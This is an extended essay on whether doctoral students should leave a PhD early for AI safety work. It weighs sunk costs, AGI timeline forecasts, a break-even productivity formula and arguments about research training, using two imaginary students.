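# Whether to leave a PhD early to do AI safety work

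## What leaving early means, and what it is compared with

Some doctoral students want to reduce the risks of advanced AI but doubt that they have time to graduate first. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, within a few years. They are deciding whether to finish the PhD or leave now for an AI company, a nonprofit or research of their own. Undergraduates face a similar choice. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the university's AI safety club, is quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* giving the usual reason for leaving, saying that if AI is about to automate someone's career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career".

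People have argued about this mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI risk, and in advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with social impact. Much of the argument depends on a person's timelines, the probabilities they give to AGI arriving by various dates. Most of it is also about whether to *start* a PhD. Someone partway through one faces a different decision, so the arguments need some adapting before they apply.

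### The degree and the work

A PhD student does original research under a supervisor and writes it up as a thesis, which examiners judge. Programmes differ a lot. According to *The disposable academic*, some involve only research, while others include classes, examinations and undergraduate teaching, and some students must first spend two years on a master's degree. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by a writer who quit an AI safety PhD in Germany, puts the length at three to seven years, depending on the country.

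Writers disagree somewhat about how much of a PhD counts as study. *Should you do a PhD*, by a physicist with a doctorate from Grenoble, calls the whole PhD "an entry level research job". Alex Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, mostly agrees, but notes that the first year or two of a US-style programme often consists of classes and is more like school. Lawsen, who was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues against treating an *n*-year PhD as an *n*-year career delay, because this ignores research done during the PhD. He cites a paper that Collin Burns produced in the second year of a PhD. How much a student loses by staying therefore depends on what they would be doing in the PhD next year.

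AI safety work covers most attempts to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, study what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Other people work on law and policy, or run the organisations. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for 80,000 Hours, its cofounder Benjamin Todd said that many of the organisations it surveyed name operations (management, hiring, accounting, finding offices) as a main shortage. Communications and policy are also short of people, and Todd thinks someone without an AI background can move into such roles within a couple of months. So some of the jobs a student might leave for make little use of a doctorate.

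Research jobs divide further into research leads, who generate and select ideas and direct projects, and research contributors, who mainly carry out research that others have set, often as engineers. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave complains that many aspiring research leads choose independent research or engineering posts, which he believes usually train them much worse than a PhD would. He does not claim that most people in the field need a PhD.

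### Two students

Ruth and Omar are imaginary PhD students. Ruth is in the first year of a five-year PhD in chemistry. Her research has nothing to do with AI, and she has no job offer. Omar is a year from finishing a thesis on AI safety, and a safety research team has offered him a position. Either of them might tell a friend, "I'm thinking of dropping out to work on AI safety," but the friend would learn very little about the decision from that.

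Omar would be leaving for a job he has already been offered. He knows the employer, the pay and roughly what the work would be, so he can compare a specific job with finishing his PhD. He can also ask whether the team would hold the place for a year. If it would, he would be choosing between the job now and the same job later with a doctorate.

Ruth would have to choose from less certain exits. She could apply for a fellowship, which in this field means a funded, mentored research placement, usually lasting some months. MATS, a well-known one, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A fellowship provides supervision and contacts, but a student who resigns a PhD place to take one needs somewhere to go when it ends. A commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that students can attend fellowships and training programmes while enrolled, so Ruth may not have to resign.

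Ruth could also do independent research, living on a grant or savings and choosing her own questions. The post lists this among the alternatives to a PhD but calls it "a very risky path, in which most people struggle". Its author complains that doctoral life involves long projects, little structure and months without feedback. An independent researcher faces the same problems without a stipend or supervisor. Finally, Ruth could leave with no plan and work out the next step afterwards.

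Two other arrangements affect how a student leaves more than where they go. Some programmes let a student leave partway with a master's degree. A student who blogs as kceades did this after receiving an offer from industry, though not for safety work. Another arrangement is a leave of absence, in which the university keeps the student's place open for an agreed period. This has option value, because the student can try a fellowship or a job before deciding whether to quit the PhD. How reliably the student can return depends on the university and, for foreign students, on their visa.

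People who stay also vary in how much they commit to their studies. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, an undergraduate who had taken up AI safety organising estimated their engagement with university at about 65% of capacity in the first semester and 40% in the second, and guessed it would be about 10% if they stayed. It therefore made no sense to compare dropping out with being a fully committed student. The same applies to a doctoral student who has half abandoned the thesis. If Ruth would spend the next four years avoiding her laboratory, leaving should be compared with that.

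### Years already spent

Someone deciding whether to start a PhD compares the whole degree with the whole of the alternative, but a student already enrolled has spent time on the degree that no decision can recover. Economists call this a sunk cost. Omar has spent four years on his PhD whether he stays or leaves, so those years count equally on both sides of his comparison and give him no reason to stay for a fifth.

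The four years Omar has already spent are no reason to stay, but they mean he needs only one more year to finish, rather than the five he faced when he applied. Whatever the degree itself is worth to him now has to be weighed against that one year, so arguments against PhDs based on their length are much weaker in his case.

The benefits still to come have changed too. Much of what a PhD gives is career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later work more effective. Omar already has most of the skills and contacts and will keep them if he leaves. By staying, he would gain one more year of practice, a finished thesis and the credential, which comes only at the end. So the standard case *for* a PhD, that it teaches people to do research, also applies to him only in part. Ruth still has four years and nearly all of the training ahead of her, so her decision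 is much closer to an applicant's.

The relevant comparison is between what the student still stands to gain by staying and the opportunity cost of the remaining time, which is the value of the best alternative they give up. Both change over time, so the comparison needs repeating now and then. Ben Heil (2021), who left a PhD for reasons unconnected with AI safety, regularly asked himself whether he should still be there. For most of the time the answer was a quick yes, but then reasons to stay became harder to find. One of his goals in going to graduate school had been to get practical experience of machine learning, because he feared that recruiters would discard his résumé without it. A student can reach a goal like that well before finishing a thesis, and it then stops being a reason to stay.

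Students also learn things during a programme that they couldn't have known as applicants. Ruth will soon know whether her supervisor is any good and whether she likes research. Both affect her personal fit, meaning how well she in particular is likely to do in a given role or programme. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who had resolved before starting to reconsider at a set point. By then they were unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the impact of their work, so they left. They think many more students should quit, and that some stay because leaving feels like failure or letting people down. That may well be right, though it is the view of someone for whom quitting turned out well.

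### Whether "dropping out" is an option at all

The AI alignment researcher Mark Xu made the best-known argument about how to set up this comparison, in a very short post titled *Dropping out isn't a plan*. It consists of a few diagrams and the sentences that join them. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The branches of a career decision should be plans, things a person could go and do.
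2. "Go into finance" is a plan. "Don't go into finance" is only the absence of one, so a diagram with those two branches looks silly.
3. "Don't go to school" is the absence of a plan in just the same way.
4. So a student should delete that branch and put specific alternatives in its place, such as working at one organisation or another, each next to "stay in school".

Xu's argument rules out comparing a PhD the student knows in detail with an alternative they haven't specified. A commenter on the post noted that continuing at school comes with a specific mental image, while dropping out is much vaguer, which makes the two hard to compare. The argument doesn't imply that students should stay. Omar passes the test because he can name the employer he would leave for, while Ruth doesn't have an alternative yet.

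Other readers doubted that the distinction is so clear. "Leave and get a job" is vaguer than "leave and work at this organisation", but it is still a rough plan, and it is hard to say how much detail would be enough. Staying can be vague too, since it might mean carrying on as before, transferring to another country or taking a gap year. For a doctoral student, it might also mean changing topic or supervisor. If Ruth could move to a group that works on machine learning, her diagram has a branch that is easy to miss when the options are labelled only "stay" and "leave".

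The most serious disagreement came from a commenter who thinks that leaving in order to reorient is a real choice, and often the one people face. On this view, most students are choosing between school and a stretch of self-directed time, in which they would read a lot and try working at a few places, rather than between school and Organisation X. A student who lists three organisations will most likely end up at none of them, so Xu's diagram could make the decision worse by leaving out the most likely outcome. It would also leave out much of the benefit of leaving, which is the chance to find options the student had not thought of.

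This seems right about exploration, but it weakens Xu's argument less than it first appears to. "Spend six months on savings, finish two projects, apply to ten places, and go back if nothing comes of it" is a plan, and it can have its own branch. The commenter also had in mind people who had never been free to direct their own attention. That describes an undergraduate better than a doctoral student, who may already direct much of their working week and could do some of the exploring without leaving.

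Another commenter mostly agreed with Xu and sorted people by how employable they are. They favour quitting for anyone an alignment organisation already wants, and for programmers, whose skills are about as good a safety net as anyone has. They think many students should stay if nobody would hire them yet, they show few signs of excelling quickly, they don't especially dislike school and they have no interest in starting things. This applies most to students who lean towards academia or theory, or who need a US visa.

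This is sensible advice for Ruth, but it is incomplete. It assumes that staying will make her easier to hire, and four more years of chemistry may do little for that unless she uses the time to learn something relevant or changes her topic. She can also find out whether she is employable by spending some evenings applying for jobs and fellowships while still enrolled. The replies will be better evidence than the argument is. Lawsen thinks that starting a PhD without first checking whether one can go straight into the work looks like a mistake, at least on the many paths that do not require the degree. Continuing a PhD for four years without checking looks like much the same mistake.

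### Where the student would go

Once the alternative to the PhD is a job at a named employer, a dispute arises that has little to do with degrees, about whether people worried about AI should work at the companies building it. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was giving up a research post at a large grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought the work suited him especially well, and he expected to learn a great deal from seeing frontier development up close. He also judged Anthropic good for the world on balance, because an AI company can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and he thought these outweighed the harm of its part in the AI race. Even if he was wrong about that, he thought he could justify joining so long as his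 own work there did good. He held these views despite putting at least a 10% probability on the technology destroying humanity's future. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) took the opposite position in an open letter of October 2026. He granted that company staff have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he asked those who truly put safety first to leave. Both men had a stake in the question. Carlsmith told readers on LessWrong that he planned, for the time being, to accept Anthropic equity, and Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, his own nonprofit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

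Some of Carlsmith's reasons apply poorly to a student. Before he joined, he had published his main views on AI and negotiated the freedom to keep writing. A new graduate will seldom have either protection against absorbing colleagues' views, and someone who has not graduated is even less likely to. Bengio's letter, however, gives no reason to finish a thesis. If Omar's offer comes from a frontier company and Bengio persuades him to decline it, he will have to look for another option, but others exist. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) described his move to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Omar could apply there too, before or after he submits his thesis.

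## How much short timelines raise the cost of staying

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (March 2023), Alex Lawsen estimated how much a six-year delay would reduce the value of someone's career, taking forecasts from Metaculus literally. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Their median date for AGI was July 2027, with a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the site's definition and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away. If we exclude the 9%, someone who spent six years preparing had a 41/91 chance, or 45%, of being ready before AGI. If their work would become worthless once AGI arrived, the delayed career would keep 45% of its value, and the delay would be worthwhile if it made them a bit more than twice as effective.

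Lawsen thought it very unlikely that all work would become worthless on that date. The definition gives some reason to agree with him, since 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that an AI model could meet a Metaculus definition of AGI and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Lawsen also distrusted the forecast and thought people should spread their probability more widely over early and late dates.

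The 45% also leaves out research done during the six years, which Lawsen thinks should count. If that research were worth half as much as the work the student would otherwise have done, the gain needed from the PhD would fall from 2.2 times to 1.6.

He concluded that a student's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than timelines do. Tristan Cook, replying to the post, agreed about personal fit but thought the title went too far. Because most people's timelines had shortened, Cook thought fewer people should probably be doing PhDs, which amounts to raising the level of fit needed to justify one. Lawsen doubted that anyone should allocate talent by first deciding what fraction of a community belongs in graduate school. But Cook's point still holds, because timelines matter for a student with middling fit, even if a student who suits the PhD extremely well, or hates it, can mostly ignore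 them.

### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Forecasters now disagree by decades. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

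The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks of work, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

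Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts at everything may require data from fields where it is slow to collect, and METR did not study that step. He also thinks Anthropic's researchers probably had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. And he finds the staff's estimates of their speedup hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was about 40%.

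The objection about other fields seems the strongest, but it is of limited help to a student considering leaving a PhD for AI safety research, because AI could automate research well before it can do everyone else's job.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

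The longest of these forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a large expert panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying these probabilities gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The definition is demanding, since AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

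The panel's forecasts may be too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The panel could still be right about 2050, since people can misjudge next year's benchmarks and still be right about how hard the last steps will be.

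Forecasts of short timelines have also changed a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his group's timelines barely changed, and in November they shortened sharply. A student who based the decision on this group's forecasts would have had to rethink it twice in a year. The AI Futures Project also said in August that its forecasts assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so anyone who expects a slowdown should expect longer timelines.

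### "Within ten years" and "in ten years"

In a post in favour of PhDs, Gleave wrote that a PhD looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better on a ten-year timeframe, because a graduate would still have around five years to contribute. A commenter objected that this confuses AI coming *in* about ten years with AI coming *within* ten years. In the first case, a student can study for five years and work for five. In the second, AI might come next year, and the commenter thought people who believe this should usually start research as soon as possible.

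A second commenter agreed that the claims differ but disputed the conclusion. They argued that research doesn't have to be useful in every world, so if a PhD makes someone's research three times better, it could be worth doing that research for half the time. They also pointed out that if the wait for AI has a half-life of ten years (half the probability of its arrival falls in the next ten years, half of the rest in the ten after that, and so on), the average wait is longer than ten years.

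Arithmetic shows that both commenters have a point. Suppose the PhD takes five years and the work done during it has no value.

- If AGI arrives in exactly ten years, the graduate keeps half of their working time before AGI, so the PhD must double their productivity to pay.
- If AGI has a half-life of ten years, with the same risk every year, the graduate keeps 71% of their expected working time. The PhD needs to make them only 1.41 times as productive, because AGI may take 20 or 30 years.
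- If AGI is certain to arrive at some point in the next ten years, with every date equally likely, the graduate keeps only a quarter. The PhD must make them four times as productive.

"Within ten years" can make waiting look better or worse than "in ten years" does, depending on how much probability lies beyond the ten years, which you can't tell from the median. In the Metaculus forecast that Lawsen used, only 7% of the probability fell in 2027, the median year, and 11% fell after 2050.

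### The sum for someone partway through

For a student already enrolled, this calculation should count only the remaining years and give some credit for research done during them. The inputs in this illustration are invented. Let *H* be the half-life of AGI in years, assuming the same risk each year, and let *r* be the years left in the PhD. A year of PhD work is worth a fraction *q* of a year in the outside job. The break-even multiplier *m* is how many times more productive the student must be after finishing than after leaving early for the two choices to come out equal.

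After *r* years, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 2^(−*r*/*H*). With constant risk, that is also the share of the student's expected working time that lies after graduation. Set the value of leaving at 1. A student who stays works at value *q* until graduation and at value *m* afterwards, so the two options are equal when

*q* × (1 − 2^(−*r*/*H*)) + *m* × 2^(−*r*/*H*) = 1

which rearranges to

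*m* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 2^(*r*/*H*)

For Omar, with one year left on his AI safety thesis, *q* = 0.5 seems reasonable. For Ruth, with four years of chemistry left, *q* is close to 0 unless she changes topic.

| Half-life of AGI (*H*) | One year left, *q* = 0.5 (Omar) | Four years left, *q* = 0.5 (Ruth, new topic) | Four years left, *q* = 0 (Ruth, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.50 | 8.50 | 16.00 |
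| 2 years | 1.21 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 5 years | 1.07 | 1.37 | 1.74 |
| 35 years | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

The forecast from Lifland and colleagues of a 35 to 65% chance before 2028 corresponds to a half-life between nine months and two years, while the expert panel's answers correspond to about 35 years. If the panel is right, timelines hardly matter for either student. With a half-life of two years, timelines matter a lot to Ruth, who would have to become four times as productive, and moderately to Omar, who would need a gain of 21%. Ruth would need much less from the degree if she could move to a safety topic, so asking about a transfer may help her more than refining her forecast.

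All these figures assume that the outside job starts at once. If Omar's offer fell through after he resigned and he spent a year looking for another without success, his break-even multiplier at a five-year half-life would drop from 1.07 to 0.93. Finishing would then have been the better choice even if it left him slightly less productive than the job would have. A lost year is more realistic for Ruth in chemistry, who has no offer. It would lower her multiplier from 1.74 to 1.52, so finishing would still have to make her at least 1.52 times as productive as the job would to be the better choice.

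The model leaves out money, health, and whether the student can stand another year. It treats work after AGI as worthless, and it uses a constant yearly risk, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate. The multiplier is easy to overestimate. People learn on the job, so Omar should compare himself as a graduate with himself after a year on a safety team, not with himself today. *q* may also depend on *H*. As Lawsen observes, short timelines are more likely if something like current AI systems can scale to AGI, and it is harder to work on the most advanced systems in academia than in industry. A student's thesis might therefore be least valuable if AGI arrives soon.

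### Whether every year counts the same

The formula takes a single half-life, but few people are sure of theirs. Suppose Ruth thinks half-lives of two years and 35 years are equally likely. Her multipliers in the two cases are 4 and 1.08, but her combined multiplier is only 1.13, because the 35-year case contains 17.5 times as many expected working years. That figure makes sense only if a year of safety work in the 2040s is worth as much as a year of it in 2027.

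Benjamin Todd disputed that assumption in a comment on Lawsen's post. In 2023 he thought the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10 to 20% when the danger arrived. A year spent building up the community is therefore worth 10 to 20% more if it comes one year sooner. He concluded that an extra year now is worth roughly 3 to 10 times an extra year a decade later. (Compounding 10 to 20% over ten years gives 2.6 to 6.2 times, so the top of his range relies on the faster early growth.) He also argued that some steps in research have to wait for others, so a hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten.

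If the value of a year's work declines steadily over a decade to between a third and a tenth of its current value, as in Todd's range, Omar's multiplier at a five-year half-life rises from 1.07 to between 1.14 and 1.22. For a student with four years left and the same *q*, it rises from 1.37 to between 1.85 and 2.69. So if Todd's objection is right, it makes a large difference to someone near the start of a PhD and a fairly small one to someone near the end.

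Lawsen accepted that the effect belonged in the calculation but said Todd had left out others that pointed the opposite way. People working just before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like. Research leads may become more useful as the field grows, if most of the newcomers are junior people who need direction. And doing a PhD mostly cuts off the most junior years of a career rather than delaying all of it. By staying, Omar gives up the work of his first year on the team, when he would contribute least. Todd agreed that there were reasons why work could become more valuable closer to AGI, and that he should have mentioned them.

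Neither of them tried to add all this up. Todd's growth argument is most convincing for people who would recruit or train others, since their work compounds. It is weaker for a student who would join a team as a research contributor, although that student would still benefit from arriving while the field is small. The argument about serial steps applies to research, but only if other people would build on the student's work.

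Lawsen also said that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, so a student can stay for now and leave if timelines shorten. But a student who learns that timelines are short only when AGI arrives has no time to switch, whereas one who leaves and then learns that timelines are long still has time to change course. Lawsen wasn't sure whether these points favored staying or leaving overall.

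### Choosing a plan without knowing the date

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd, of the MATS fellowship, proposed a way to plan when AGI timelines are uncertain. He asks people to write down their probabilities for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe, multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and pursue the plan with the highest result. Kidd had noticed people abandoning their other plans for projects that could help only if AGI came soon, though many of them lacked the experience to contribute much in that case.

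Taken literally, the last step can give the wrong answer, because it counts only what each plan achieves if AGI comes on the date that plan was made for. Suppose Ruth gives 45% to AGI in 2028 and 55% to 2032. Leaving now would achieve 3 units of good if AGI comes in 2028, and finishing first would achieve 4 if it comes in 2032. Kidd's method multiplies each value by its probability, which gives 1.35 for leaving and 2.2 for finishing, so Ruth stays. But if leaving would also achieve 3 units if AGI comes in 2032, its expected value is 3. Finishing achieves nothing if AGI comes in 2028, so its expected value is still 2.2, and she should leave. Kidd does suggest blending plans, and choosing one that does some good on every date if one is averse to risk. Scoring every plan against every date is a safer way to do the same thing.

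Commenters on the post were more worried about the estimates people would use in it. One thought newcomers overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute, since a few had done useful work within their first year, though usually with a background in machine learning. Another had often heard aspiring researchers say they were choosing a PhD because they would have no impact if timelines were short. This commenter thought they were overlooking governance and outreach, where they might be useful sooner. A third noted that the plan a person follows determines what they learn about their own abilities. Ruth would learn very little about whether she is good at safety research from four more years in a chemistry laboratory, so her estimates would be no better at the end.

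The exercise also leaves open whether the same person can do more good if AGI comes soon. In a comment on Lawsen's post, Todd assumed that the safety community can do more good in that case, so people should act as if timelines were shorter than they believe. Someone who assigns a one-third probability to each of short, medium and long timelines might want the community to put 70% of its effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the other two.

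Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI taking over. But longer timelines give money, researchers and understanding more time to grow before the critical period. If humanity avoids a takeover, the authors roughly estimate that the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by around 1.5 points in the 2027 world for the short timeline to be the better one to work on.

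The authors say those numbers could easily have come out differently on another day, with the short-timeline future ranked highest. Their exception is more relevant here. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can do direct work immediately may well clear the bar, and should focus on short timelines. Omar plausibly qualifies, since he has worked on safety for four years and could join a team next month. Ruth would have to learn the field first, and if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, that would take up much of the time she gained by leaving her PhD.

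## What research training the remaining years would add

Finishing a PhD can make up for lost time only if the remaining years make the student much better at something, and the usual candidate is research itself. Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the most detailed case that a PhD teaches research better than the alternatives do. His case is about people who want to become research leads, and it goes roughly like this:

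1. AI safety is short of research leads. Few people can develop a convincing new research agenda, and those who can are also able to train others.
2. Leads need adequate engineering or mathematics, but research taste sets them apart: they can judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing.
3. People acquire taste by having ideas and finding out which were good. Testing one idea can take six months, so someone who learns only from results learns slowly.
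4. An experienced mentor can often recognise a dead end at once and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore learn something every week.
5. A good PhD supplies that mentor, other researchers to learn from, several years of funding and the freedom to try one's own ideas. Independent researchers usually lack the mentor, and engineers mostly carry out other people's ideas.

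Someone who gets a lesson every week for five years gets about 250, compared with ten for someone who gets one every six months. But a mentor's opinion is a less reliable lesson than an experimental result, because the mentor may be wrong.

Gleave heavily qualifies the claim. He thinks the skill takes around five years to learn, so short timelines count against the path. He says a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles, and that people who want to be excellent research contributors will learn faster as engineers on a great team. He also allows that the field may not need many new agendas. If current approaches are mostly sufficient, the most valuable work may be implementing them.

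Gleave's evidence is mostly his own experience, plus the observation that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. That pattern could arise because people with the potential to lead research tend to go to graduate school, and Gleave says that admissions might explain a lot of the apparent benefit. The pattern also has exceptions. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

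### Bad advisers and good employers

One reader thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods. Some students learn to write in a way that sounds clever and hides what they did, and some face incentives to commit fraud. This reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research unless the adviser does clear and honest work.

Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisers, but disagreed that a PhD under one is worthless. Students also learn from classes, lab mates, postdocs and peer review. They pick up simple habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these habits missing in safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. This is a decent argument for someone starting out,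 but a weaker reason for Omar to stay for a fifth year, since he has presumably been reporting confidence intervals for years.

The same reader was willing to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities, and guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research at least as well as most PhDs. Someone who had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree described getting mentorship from their manager, seeking advice from many colleagues and spending a lot of time on their own research directions, but warned that their case was unusual. Another commenter, who knew Google and DeepMind through friends, doubted that the incentives there suited training researchers from scratch.

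Gleave worries that managers at companies often set the agenda, which leaves engineers little chance to practise choosing what to work on. He has a similar worry about safety nonprofits, where the staff may also be too junior to mentor well. But he accepts that some teams would teach more than a PhD. Omar can find out whether his is one of them by asking who would review his ideas, how often, and whether anyone at his level has recently run a project of their own.

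Theses unrelated to safety are a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience estimated that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. They said their own PhD had probably been worth it, but because of its subject matter. Gleave similarly concedes that a PhD trains people very well to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety, unless people around them care about that. He suggests filling this gap with workshops, internships and time at a safety hub.

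Four more years of chemistry would make Ruth better at designing controls and at telling a result from noise, and some of that would carry over to AI safety work. But a chemist's sense of which experiments will work comes from seeing many chemistry experiments, and she would have to build most of the equivalent for AI afterwards.

### What the German student found missing

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists research taste first among the good reasons to do one, and says people wouldn't develop it if a boss simply told them what to work on. It agrees with Gleave that fast feedback is the key to learning, but says PhD students don't get it, because projects take months or years and the supervisor, who may not be an expert in the topic, might meet the student once a week.

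One meeting a week would meet Gleave's minimum, which for most people is an hour every other week. But Gleave is talking about a mentor's feedback on a proposal, which can come within days, while the German student was waiting to learn whether a finished project would be published or used. A supervisor can't speed that up much.

People inside AI companies hear about safety problems as they arise and know what evidence would persuade decision-makers. Academics, in the author's experience, often have to guess which problems are urgent, and their first question about a project tends to be whether it would make a popular paper. The author thinks most papers have no effect on the world, but makes an exception for fundamental research, which nobody expects companies to adopt straight away. Gleave concedes that a PhD is better for learning which research will work than which research matters, and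 the author agrees.

University researchers also have little computing power and can't inspect the internals of the most advanced commercial models. When a reader asked how much the shortage of computing power matters, the author called it "a medium-sized deal". Academics can still study how small models work, build benchmarks or look for ways to make models misbehave. But the author regularly dropped ideas for experiments because of the shortage, and that must slow down learning as well as research.

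The author saw PhDs harm other students' mental health as well as their own, and says studies support the view that this is common. They blame isolation, lack of structure and a peer review system whose verdicts seemed random. Gleave, who enjoyed his own PhD, also calls graduate students' mental health "notoriously bad". His impression is that it may be as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment nonprofits, but is often better in structured jobs with good managers. If so, a miserable student who leaves to do independent research may remain miserable. Averages should matter less to Ruth and Omar than to applicants, because Ruth and Omar already know how their own programmes affect them. A student who is too unhappy to work is also getting little training, even if the programme could teach them a lot.

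One commenter disagreed with the author's advice that more students should quit, arguing that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get a place. The commenter's reasons were that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for people without a doctorate, and that students who choose their topics strategically can avoid many of the other problems. The commenter agreed that many people mistake a wish to stay at university for a wish to do research, and recommended working in a normal job first. The commenter also advertised a doctoral programme at Lancaster, so neither side was disinterested.

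### What is left to learn in each year

How much training a student would lose by leaving depends on which years are left. Gleave's advice on how to use a PhD gives a rough timetable. In the first year or two, students should learn to carry out projects, which can be based on other people's ideas and unrelated to safety. Meanwhile, they should keep a list of ideas, turn the best into one- or two-page proposals and ask safety researchers to criticise them. After that, they should work increasingly on their own ideas and eventually try to develop a research agenda.

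By this timetable, students spend the early years learning what Gleave thinks companies often teach faster and better. The training that is hard to get elsewhere comes mostly in the middle years, when students have enough skill to test ideas and enough freedom to choose them. So a student who leaves a good safety group at the start of the third year may give up more than one who leaves in the first or final year.

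How much Omar would learn in the fifth year depends on how he would spend it. He would learn little about choosing problems by turning finished papers into thesis chapters, but he might learn a lot from a new project of his own with a supervisor who argues with him about it every week. He also has to compare that with what the safety team would teach him in the same year. With a five-year half-life for AGI, finishing would need to make him only 7% more productive than leaving, but he may not gain even that much from a year of formatting chapters.

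The first years of Ruth's PhD would teach her to carry out research in the wrong field. The more useful middle years are still ahead, but they would help her mainly if she spent them choosing problems in AI.

### Changing topic or supervisor

She may be able to do that without resigning. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, started a PhD in Oregon in 2016. In 2018 he decided he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. That gave him the courage to look for a new adviser who would let him work on safety, even if he lost his funding. He finished in 2022 with a dissertation on the dangers of AGI and two papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had selected as spotlights. He then went to CHAI as a postdoc.

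The change of adviser freed Turner to choose good problems, but he still had to learn how. He later thought he had spent far too long on two lines of work because proving theorems felt good and the problems were familiar. He had also deferred too much to high-status researchers and worried about looking foolish. He recognised most of these mistakes only in the final spring of his PhD, partly because another researcher, Quintin Pope, introduced him to an unfamiliar theory. This suggests that the last year of a PhD can teach a lot about research taste, but it is weaker evidence for staying enrolled, since Turner could have had the same conversations in a job.

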